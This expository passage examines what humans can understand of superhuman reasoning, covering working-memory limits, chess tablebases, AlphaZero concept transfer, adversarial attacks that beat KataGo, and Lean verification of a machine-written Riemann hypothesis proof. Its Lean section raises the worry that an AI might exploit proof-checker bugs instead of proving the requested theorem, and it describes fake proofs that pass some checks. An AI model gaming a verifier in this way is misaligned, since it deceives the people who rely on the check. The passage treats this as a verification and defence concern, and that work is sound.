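Other facts cannot be shortened even in this way. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Ω, as the probability that a computer program eventually stops if each of its binary digits is chosen by tossing a coin. The digits of Ω are so patternless that axioms which take N binary digits to write down can settle only about N digits of Ω, give or take a fixed amount, no matter how long the proofs are. Proving more digits requires adding about as much information to the axioms as those digits contain, so in that sense these facts have no explanation shorter than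 themselves.

Chaitin's facts are much rarer in practice than the chess endgame results that are called brute facts in a looser sense. A short program generates every digit of pi, including the billionth, even though that digit looks arbitrary. A short program can also find a fifty-move endgame win, because it needs only the rules of chess and an exhaustive search. Readers find these short explanations unsatisfying because they take so long to carry out. An AI has no advantage with Ω, since it cannot deduce Ω's digits from simpler facts either.

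### How many things a reader can consider at once

Even a short argument can contain a step that nobody can take in. In the experiment reported in *How many variables can humans process?*, people did no better than chance with five interacting variables. They saw bar graphs of invented data on everyday topics and had to choose the wording that made a description fit the graph. A simple description might state that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. A further variable, such as whether the cakes had icing, could change how much stronger it was. Halford and colleagues designed the experiment so that inexperience could not easily explain the failures. Their 30 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to interpreting such data.

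The experiment also controlled for the amount of material. Every variable had two values, so a graph of a three-way interaction had eight bars. The comparison task used two separate two-way interactions, which also had eight bars in total. Participants therefore read the same number of bars in both tasks but had to relate more variables at once in the three-way task. A typical comment on the four-way problems, quoted by the researchers' university, was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). The study was small, used one kind of task, and did not test the effect of years of practice with five-way interactions.

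A person with a pencil can still calculate a five-way interaction. Five variables with two values each give 32 bars. The person subtracts the frozen bar from the fresh one in each pair, which leaves 16 differences, then subtracts those in pairs to get eight, then four, two and one. Each of the 31 subtractions involves only two numbers, and the last result is the size of the interaction. The person can be sure this result is correct without understanding what it means for the cakes.

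Halford, Wilson and Phillips call this method segmentation in *Relational knowledge*. They measure the complexity of a relation by its number of slots. "Larger than" has two slots, for a larger thing and a smaller one, and a sum such as 2 + 3 = 5 has three. They say people can process one relation with four slots at a time, and have to break up anything more complex or recode it into fewer parts, which is also called chunking.

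Once a reader has chunked several items into one, they can't use the relations between those items without unpacking the chunk. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can treat this relation between three quantities as one quantity by reading it off a dial, and that is enough for keeping to a speed limit. But to work out how the speed would change if the same journey took twice as long, the driver has to unpack the chunk. A step in an argument is therefore hard to chunk if it depends on the relations inside many chunks at once.

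According to Andrews and colleagues, the demand of a task depends on its hardest step, not the total amount of work. If so, a patient reader has a better chance of following a million easy steps than a single step with ten inseparable variables. They tested their measure of complexity with a puzzle in which people plan how to move four coloured disks between three poles. To move a white disk with a yellow one on top of it, for example, people have to plan both moves together. The number of things people had to relate at once predicted well how hard they found each puzzle. But puzzles that scored high on this measure also tended to need more moves. The 83 participants also had an average age of about 66, and 43 of them had had a stroke, so the study supports the general idea better than it supports any exact limit for a healthy expert.

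Psychologists still disagree about the number of items people can hold in mind. A common test briefly shows some coloured squares, then shows them again and asks whether a particular square has changed colour. If someone remembers k of the N squares and guesses about the rest, then

k = N × (H + C − 1),

where H is the proportion of changes the person detects and C is the proportion of unchanged squares they recognise as unchanged. Someone who sees eight squares and scores 75 per cent on both has a capacity of four. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared this test with one that had previously given estimates near seven. In that test, people first learn to press a different key for each of nine visual features, then see figures that combine up to eight of the features. The key-pressing test gave an estimate about one item higher than the squares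 test did when the squares appeared only briefly. Morra and colleagues suggest that both tests measure the same capacity, and that the squares test uses up one unit of it on carrying out the task. On any of these estimates, the capacity is far below fifty.

Chunking does not always save memory. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Norris, Kalm and Hall, 2019) reports six experiments with lists of words. People seemed to compress familiar groups of three words in memory but not groups of two, apparently because the effort of recoding a pair outweighed the memory saved.

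The number of interacting variables does not by itself determine whether notation can help. If a hall light has fifty switches and flipping any one of them toggles the light, the effect of each switch depends on the positions of the other forty-nine. This is a fifty-way interaction, yet one sentence describes it completely: the light is on when an odd number of switches are up.

Now suppose somebody wired the light at random, so that each of the 2⁵⁰ possible settings has an arbitrary result. The only full description is a table with more than 10¹⁵ entries, which would take about 36 million years to read at one entry a second. No notation could make a typical table of this kind much shorter.

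An AI that predicted when the light was on would need a rule between these extremes, because it could not store the random table either. The rule might consist of a million numbers that together give the right answer for every setting. Readers might never find a group of numbers with a meaning of its own, however long they studied the rule.

### Mistakes that a second reading misses

A reader who can follow every step may still overlook a fault. Suppose a careful reader misses one in every 10,000 faulty steps. Across many long arguments containing 100,000 faulty steps in total, they should expect to miss 10. If a second, equally careful reader checks the same steps independently, the chance that both miss a particular fault is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million, so the expected number of faults that both miss falls to 0.001. In general, if there are F faulty steps and r readers work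 independently, each missing a proportion p of the faults, the expected number of faults that all of them miss is F × pʳ.

Slips of attention matter even more to someone who carries out an AI's program by hand. At one slip in every 10,000 operations, a trillion operations would contain 100 million slips, and each could spoil everything that depended on it. With extra time, the person could catch nearly all of them by doing every operation twice and comparing the results before going on. Both attempts would be wrong on about 10,000 operations, and a slip would escape notice only where the two wrong results agreed.

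The calculation is valid only if the readings are independent. Suppose the first reader misses 10 faults, 5 through inattention and 5 because of a misconception that the second reader shares. The second reader will catch nearly all of the first 5 but none of the others, which will remain even after a hundred readings by people with the same misconception. Poincaré's example fits this case because any number of earlier mathematicians would have approved a step that assumed every continuous curve has a tangent.

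Someone who rereads their own work is less independent than another reader, because they bring the same misunderstandings to it each time. Even publication can leave a serious gap in a proof undetected, as happened with John Britton's 282-page attempt to settle Burnside's problem, a question about the algebraic structures called groups. Choosing readers with different training helps, as does testing the conclusion by a different method.

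An AI's mistakes may also be harder to notice than a colleague's. If developers reward a system whenever readers approve of its arguments, the training discourages only the mistakes that readers notice. A reader who misses one in 10,000 ordinary mistakes might miss a much larger proportion of the mistakes that remain after such training.

### Which limits yield to time

With enough time, a reader can follow long chains of simple steps and overcome slips of attention, but the time needed varies enormously. One person could read 850 megabytes in a career, a community could read 13 gigabytes over several generations, and only an imaginary immortal reader with more paper than the universe can hold could read a googolplex of symbols.

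If a problem has a simple structure that its present form hides, as with the fifty switches or Lasker's theorem, better notation can make it understandable when more time alone cannot. People may need a long time to find that notation, but an AI might find it for them. Neither time nor notation will shorten a random table or explain the digits of Ω. Rereading won't correct a misconception that readers share, but someone who doesn't share it may see the mistake at once.

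## What people have understood of superhuman chess and Go

Chess and Go players have spent years trying to learn from programs far stronger than they are. They have complete records of the programs' games and strong reasons to study them. According to *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, the chess program Stockfish 17 has an estimated rating above 3,600, while the highest-rated human had 2,839 in August 2025. These are Elo ratings, under which a player rated d points below an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point. If the two ratings are comparable, the best human would score about one point in 81 games against Stockfish.

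The difference is even larger in Go. No human has been rated above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game, reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. By the same formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

### Search and learned evaluation

A game program's strength comes partly from search and partly from evaluation. Search means trying out moves, the replies to them, and so on, while evaluation means judging a position without playing on from it. Stockfish searches to a set depth, evaluates the positions it reaches by factors such as the pieces left and the safety of the kings, and then works backwards, assuming each player will choose the best move available.

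KataGo, which learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues studied it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses the probabilities to decide which lines to try and the estimates to judge where those lines lead. Training then adjusts the network so that its immediate choice of move comes closer to the search's choice. The network therefore stores, in compressed form, some of what earlier searches found. Some chess networks even look a little ahead within their own layers, so search and evaluation are not fully separate.

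Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network without search plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. When it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than any human.

A patient person can understand much more of an engine's search than of its evaluation. Each line of the search is a series of legal moves that anyone can play out on a board, stopping wherever a different reply looks better. The evaluation is a calculation with millions of learned numbers that produces an estimate, such as a 63 per cent chance of winning. Repeating the arithmetic would not show what is good about the position.

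### Checking a forced mate by hand

When a search reaches checkmate in every line, a reader can check the result without trusting an evaluation. For example, a program might report that White can force mate in three moves and give White's best answer to every Black reply. If Black has 30 legal replies to each of White's first two moves, the reader has 30 × 30 = 900 lines to check, which takes two and a half hours at ten seconds a line.

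Finding the mate without help would be much harder. If White also has 30 moves to choose from each turn, there are 30⁵ lines, or about 24 million. A reader who has the program's answer can skip almost all of them.

The saving is not enough for longer mates. A mate in n moves has 30ⁿ⁻¹ lines to check, or about 2 × 10¹³ for a mate in ten. At ten seconds a line, the reader would need more than six million years, even though each line is short and easy to follow.

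This calculation treats every line as separate, but different lines often reach the same position. A reader who records each result needs to examine each position only once. This greatly reduces the work when few pieces remain, because they can be arranged in relatively few ways.

### Tables of perfect play

Endgame tablebases take full advantage of this. A program builds one backwards from the end of the game:

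1. It lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, with each player to move, and marks the checkmates.
2. It marks as won in one move every position from which a player can move to a checkmate.
3. It marks as lost every position in which all of a player's moves lead to positions that the opponent has won.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with the newly marked positions, so that each round adds longer wins. When a round marks nothing new, the remaining positions are draws.

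Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built an early table of about four million entries for king and queen against king and rook. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) recalls that Thompson explained the method with a parable in which God works out the table for all 32 pieces. People have completed tables for up to seven pieces. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports 423,836,835,667,331 positions, which take up 18.4 terabytes when compressed. Lichess has since added a partial eight-piece table covering about half of the eight-piece endings in practical games.

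The longest wins in these tables are far longer than players had imagined. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports a 262-move win with six pieces, which Lewis Stiller found in 1991. With seven pieces, Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a position in 2006 in which the stronger side needs 517 moves just to reach a simpler ending that is clearly won. A forced mate in 549 moves followed in 2012. Many people then expected eight-piece endings to produce wins of more than 1,000 moves, but when Bourzutschky examined the ones without pawns, the record rose only slightly. In 2022 he reported a 584-move win from an eight-piece position with one pawn on each side.

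A person can verify a table without rebuilding it, as long as it lists how many moves each win takes. If an entry gives a win in twelve, the reader checks that every reply to the recommended move leads to a position listed as a win in eleven or fewer. If every entry passes, the table is right about its wins, because each one leads step by step to checkmate. At five minutes each, checking Thompson's four million entries would take about 170 working years, which a small group could manage, but checking the seven-piece table would take about 18 billion.

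Someone who had checked every entry in Thompson's table might still be unable to play the ending, because they would know that each move was right without knowing what the moves had in common.

### The human window

The computer scientist Donald Michie studied chess endings because they made this problem easy to see. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, describes how he compared different programs that could play the same ending perfectly. A program might contain only the rules of chess and an instruction to search to the end of the game. People can easily understand such a program, but nobody could carry it out in their head. The opposite extreme is a table that lists the best move for each position. Anyone can look up a move in it, but it contains no reasons for the moves.

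Other programs fall between these extremes. Some group positions by features that a player can recognise and give a rule for each group. Others divide the endgame into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge, and search only as far as the next goal. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out. A person can master a superhuman player's method only if some version of it falls inside that window.

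At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played with the queen against Thompson's table, which defended with the rook. Masters believed they could always win with the queen, and against human opponents they usually did. But neither player could beat the table, even after many attempts. They wanted to know the ideas behind its defence, but could not learn them from Thompson or the program, because the table contained only positions and moves.

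Players improved somewhat with study. The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed in 1978, but he studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one allowed before the defender could claim a draw. Perfect play would have taken 31 moves. In the 1980s John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, took up the harder ending of two bishops against a knight. Players had long believed that the knight could hold out in certain positions, until Thompson's table showed that the bishops win in at most 66 moves. Roycroft studied the ending at length with the table's help but only partly mastered it.

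These endings may still have structure that people can learn, since tables are hard to learn from and none of these players had anything like unlimited time. Van Emden and Vellino describe a program for queen against rook that divides the ending into stages and recognises each stage with a few easily computed tests. It runs quickly on a cheap laptop. At least part of that ending can therefore be turned into concepts, even though Berliner and Day could not extract them during a conference.

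The 517-move win may be different. Nobody has described it in terms of stages and goals, and attempts to learn much shorter endings have been discouraging. Even if such a description exists, its rules might need so many exceptions that learning them would be little better than memorising the table.

Michie thought the same problem would arise wherever people had to supervise a program. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept operators to override the computer if something went wrong. The operators could not make sense of what the computer did, so they kept intervening when it was working properly. Once they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when they should have.

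### Concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero cannot store every position it might meet, so its network has to generalise, which makes it a more promising source of concepts than a table. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activity, even though AlphaZero was not trained on human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. When AlphaZero considers a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and compared it with inferior lines that the search had considered and rejected. They then looked for a set of weights v such that

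v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the list of numbers for the preferred line, z⁻ is the list for an inferior one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The weights pick out something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, so that most of them were zero.

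This procedure yields many candidates, including well-known ideas and patterns that occur in only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a given concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Keeping only the concepts that could be taught this way eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A further test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

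Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines of play for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

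| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Results improved on eight of the concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One of the puzzles shows what there was to learn. White can develop a bishop to e3, a natural move and the one the grandmaster chose. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, inviting Black to attack it by moving a pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter of Black's king, so in one line White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn is not on h6.

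Players already knew about provoking weaknesses, and a grandmaster who sees this example can look for similar chances elsewhere. But whether the sacrifice works depends on the position of one pawn, so a player who uses the concept to find such a move still has to calculate whether it is good.

The experiment is encouraging, but it was small and had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers did have a comparison when they taught the early version of AlphaZero, which they tested against a version trained on random positions. Seeing any set of strange and excellent moves might have prompted the players to look for strange moves in the second round. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players at this level always look for such moves. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. But the scores could understate what the players learned, because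 the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

The selection of concepts also limits what we can conclude from the study. The researchers considered only concepts that a simple weighted sum could represent, and kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. The study therefore shows that some of what AlphaZero has learned is probably within human reach, but doesn't measure how much is not. The researchers had trouble putting even the successful concepts into words, and describe the one behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages.

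The grandmasters also had limited time. They studied a few dozen puzzles and could not test their own ideas by playing them out against AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues think that unlimited time and being able to do so might have produced deeper understanding.

### Go after Move 37

Go players have carried out a much larger and less controlled experiment. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. After losing to a later version in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human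 Creativity*. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11.

Programs of similar strength became publicly available in 2017, and professionals began to study with them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo to compare the winning chances after each human move with those after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game.

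New moves in Go got better after AlphaGo. Before it, a move that took a game beyond known play scored on average 0.61 points lower on the researchers' quality index than other moves by comparable players at the same stage. Afterwards the difference shrank to 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved too.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these had also improved. So had moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. The improvement also appeared after the twentieth move, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

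If understanding includes being able to use an idea in new situations, as Avigad holds, this is good evidence that professionals have understood something, though not that they can explain it. The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game. It also measured quality by KataGo's evaluations, so professionals who had picked up the program's mistakes along with its insights would also have appeared to improve.

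A natural experiment provides evidence that the programs caused the change, which the timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The same review reports that younger players gained considerably more than older ones, so the ability to absorb a new style may depend on more than the time available.

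### A mistake that people can see and the program cannot

People have also found that superhuman programs can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary used a trap to win 97.3 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, yet it lost to human amateurs.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary induced KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then surrounded it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the whole group. A human player would see the danger and avoid it.

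One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the plan by studying records of the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several strong programs in the same way.

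Giving KataGo more search time did not fix the problem. When it searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games to the adversary. A longer search still goes wrong if it relies on an evaluation with the same blind spot, just as rereading an argument doesn't remove a reader's misconception.

KataGo's developers added positions with this trap to its training, and the original adversary then rarely won. But the researchers trained the adversary further, and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a newer adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

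A person can therefore catch a superhuman program in a mistake without being the better player. But people had not found this one through patience alone. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Finding it took another program, although people could then understand the trap by looking at the games. It is less clear why KataGo makes this mistake. The researchers found that its network's response to a ring begins to differ strongly, at a particular layer, from its response to a nearly identical position without one. This shows where to look for an explanation.

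### Whether unlimited thinking time would be enough

Correspondence chess comes closest to testing what long thought can do. Players send their moves by post or over the internet and may spend days on each one, trying out moves on a board and keeping notes. Before computers were strong, this produced much deeper analysis than ordinary play. It no longer tests unaided thought, because the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows players to consult engines. In the federation's strongest tournaments, nearly all games now end in draws.

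Those draws show that a person with an engine and plenty of time is very hard to beat, but not how much the person contributes. They also suggest that drawing against an engine may take less skill than playing as well as it does. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a patient player only has to avoid mistakes that lose the game. Someone working without an engine for weeks on each move might manage that fairly often, though modern tournaments provide no evidence either way.

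Go leaves less room for error than chess because most scoring rules prevent draws. The question is whether a person examining positions by hand could gain as much as KataGo does from search. Searching 4,096 positions per move is enough to make KataGo superhuman. At one minute per position, a person would need about 68 hours per move. A player who made 120 moves would take roughly four working years to finish a game, which is well within a career.

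However, the person would have to judge each position in a minute as well as the network does. KataGo's network without search is about as strong as a leading European player, but that player relies on reading ahead during a game, which the network does not do. With only a minute per position, the person would probably judge less accurately than the network, and errors would accumulate over thousands of judgements. More time per position and better concepts, including any learned from programs, would help, but no experiment has tested whether they would be enough.

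An immortal player could work out every position to the end instead of relying on good judgement. Van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of 10⁵⁰ legal positions for chess, and Wang and colleagues give about 10¹⁷² for Go. The immortal would then play perfectly and beat or draw with any engine. But like someone who had copied out Thompson's table, they could choose the right move every time and explain it only by saying that they had tried all the others.

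## How a computer can check a proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians have argued since the 1970s about theorems that, like chess tablebase entries, rest on a calculation too long to repeat by hand. The first famous case was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer in 1976. The argument returned in November 2026, when Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines.

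### The four-colour theorem and surveyable proofs

The proof starts from the assumption that some maps need five colours, and uses one of these with as few countries as possible. No country in this map can have exactly three neighbours. If one did, merging it with a neighbour would give a smaller map that needs only four colours. When the country is put back, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free. The original map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption.

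Every map of the relevant kind has a country with five or fewer neighbours, so ruling out those few cases would be enough. Alfred Kempe published such an argument in 1879, but it failed for countries with five neighbours, and mathematicians took about ten years to notice. Appel and Haken replaced the small cases with 1,478 larger arrangements of countries. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of these arrangements, and used a program to show that it cannot contain any. *The Crucial Role of Proof* (Womack, 1993) reports that the program ran for more than 1,200 hours. One arrangement had 199,291 colourings to examine, which would take a person more than a year of full-time work at a minute each.

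The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem as proved changes the meaning of "proof". He held that a proof is convincing, can in principle be written out in a strict logical language, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can read it through and check it as a whole. The four-colour proof is not surveyable. Mathematicians accept its longest step because they trust a machine, and Tymoczko compared running the machine to doing an experiment. On this view, people know the theorem from experience, as they know results in physics, and cannot be more certain of it than of those results.

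Tymoczko also imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon, who justifies some steps with the words "proof too long, but I have verified it". Other Martians come to rely on Simon's results, and Tymoczko thought relying on a computer was much the same.

The main reply came from the philosopher Paul Teller. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) quotes him at length. He thought Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A professor's argument does not become a different kind of argument if a student cannot follow it, or even if nobody can. Worries about computer error are worries about whether the proof is correct. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that calculations by hand also depend on experience, since a person adding up a long column of figures relies on having copied them correctly.

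Teller's distinction seems right, and it matters for a reader with unlimited time. Womack points out that Tymoczko must mean that nobody can survey the proof *in practice*, because a person who lived long enough could perform every operation the computer did. Using a computer also does not turn mathematics into an experimental science. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson noted in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) that extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof.

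Appel recalled that in an early audience, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct. The younger listeners' doubt was reasonable. In 1993 Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to read the original proof, soon gave up, and devised a simpler one that also needed a computer.

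Both versions combined an argument for people to read with a program they had to trust. Running the program again would not reveal a programmer's mistake, because it would repeat the mistake. In a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy had called for more use of the computer, including a proof that the program was correct. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* describes how his team went further and in 2005 completed a formal proof of the entire theorem, which a program called Coq checked step by step.

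### How Lean checks a proof

Coq and Lean are proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, the work goes as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem's statement in Lean's language, using terms whose definitions lead back to a few basic notions.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof. They can use automated tools to fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands the proof into a complete record in which every inference is explicit.
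4. Lean passes this record to its kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects each inference according to fixed rules.
5. On request, Lean lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, including any that entered through an earlier result.

A complete proof can fit on one line:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the theorem. It says that for any statements p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" also holds. The part after `:=` is the proof. A proof of "p and q" consists of a proof of p followed by a proof of q, so `h.1` is the proof of p and `h.2` is the proof of q. The brackets join them in reverse order. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because it puts a proof of p where the theorem requires a proof of q.

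Some proofs leave a calculation to the kernel:

```
theorem two_and_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

Here `rfl` is the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel computes 2 + 2, gets 4, and finds the same number on both sides. Gonthier's proof handles the largest map arrangements in almost the same way, though each has about 20 million cases. His team first proved that their checking program never wrongly approves an arrangement. They then needed only a few lines to have Coq run the program on each arrangement.

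The kernel examines the finished record, so it does not matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like the two factors of 8,051. If Simon wrote proofs in Lean, the other Martians would need to trust the kernel rather than Simon. They could also write their own kernel, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as feasible for "citizen scientists".

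### The checks on the Riemann proof

The places where the zeta function equals zero determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released Claude's proof of this conjecture on 20 November 2026. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, with no paper to explain them. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the files contained no comments and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

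Mathematicians and programmers had checked the proof within a day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) records the first four checks below, which finished on 21 November. The fifth comes from *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Mathlib is the library of definitions and theorems that most Lean users share.

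| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling every module | All 175,187 compiled | Missing files and steps that Lean cannot process |
| Listing the axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms | Unfinished steps and hidden assumptions, such as an axiom that simply asserts the hypothesis |
| Replaying every module through the kernel | All 175,187 accepted | Code that bypassed the kernel during compilation |
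| Running a second, independently written kernel, nanoda | No errors in 1,484,729 definitions and theorems | A bug in Lean's own kernel that nanoda does not share |
| Comparing statements with two tools | Exact match with Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis | A proof of some other theorem under the same name |

No single check would have exposed all six fakes among the seven tiny Lean files that Sonny tested in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*. All seven compile without errors. One is an ordinary proof, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. The list of axioms exposes two of the fakes, and replaying the files through the kernel exposes another. The other three pass every kernel check because they are valid proofs of statements that only look wrong or surprising, so a person has to read the definitions to see the trick.

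Deliberate tricks are a reasonable concern when an AI writes the proof. Lean's manual recommends the strictest checks for "malicious" proofs, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding bugs in proof assistants, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in the independent checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some users began to wonder whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving what they had asked for, but he has not seen an AI try this without being told to.

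Breitner responded with a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. It accepted the Riemann proof too. The communities ran these checks on an exported copy containing only the proof record, so that any harmful code in the original files could not interfere.

The exported record fills about 61.6 gigabytes, and con-leche checked it in three and a quarter minutes on a large computer (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Someone reading one character a second without sleeping would need about 1,950 years to read it, and longer to do the calculations that the record leaves to the kernel. Every inference is simple, so a community could in principle follow the proof over many generations, but its members might still have no idea why the hypothesis is true.

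### Reading the formal statement

The comparison of statements shows that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib defines it. People have to judge whether the definition is right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging such proofs, shows how easily a definition can go wrong. For example, someone might express Fermat's Last Theorem by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This compiles without an error, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

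Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes two lines. It covers every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, except those that two clauses exclude. The clause `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` requires that no natural number n gives s = −2(n + 1), which excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The clause `s ≠ 1` excludes 1. The remaining zeros must have a real part of ½, which puts them on Riemann's line. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests what happens without each clause. The zeta function is zero at every negative even number, so without the first clause, s = −2 would be a counterexample and the statement would be false.

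The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. David Loeffler first announced the statement without the clause about s = 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out that if the assigned value happened to be 0, s = 1 would be a counterexample. The value is in fact about −0.977, so the clause makes no difference.

Mistakes like these make a statement false, so it can never have a valid proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. For example, suppose someone added the condition that the real part of s is greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the new statement would be trivially true. Lean would accept a short proof of it, and every check in the table could pass if the comparison used the same weakened statement.

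A reader also has to make sure that `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. Experts in number theory have examined Mathlib's definition, and Sutherland confirmed that the Mathlib files used in the proof were identical to the official ones. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes a proof of Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions that relies on Mathlib's theory of these functions. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made that proof impossible.

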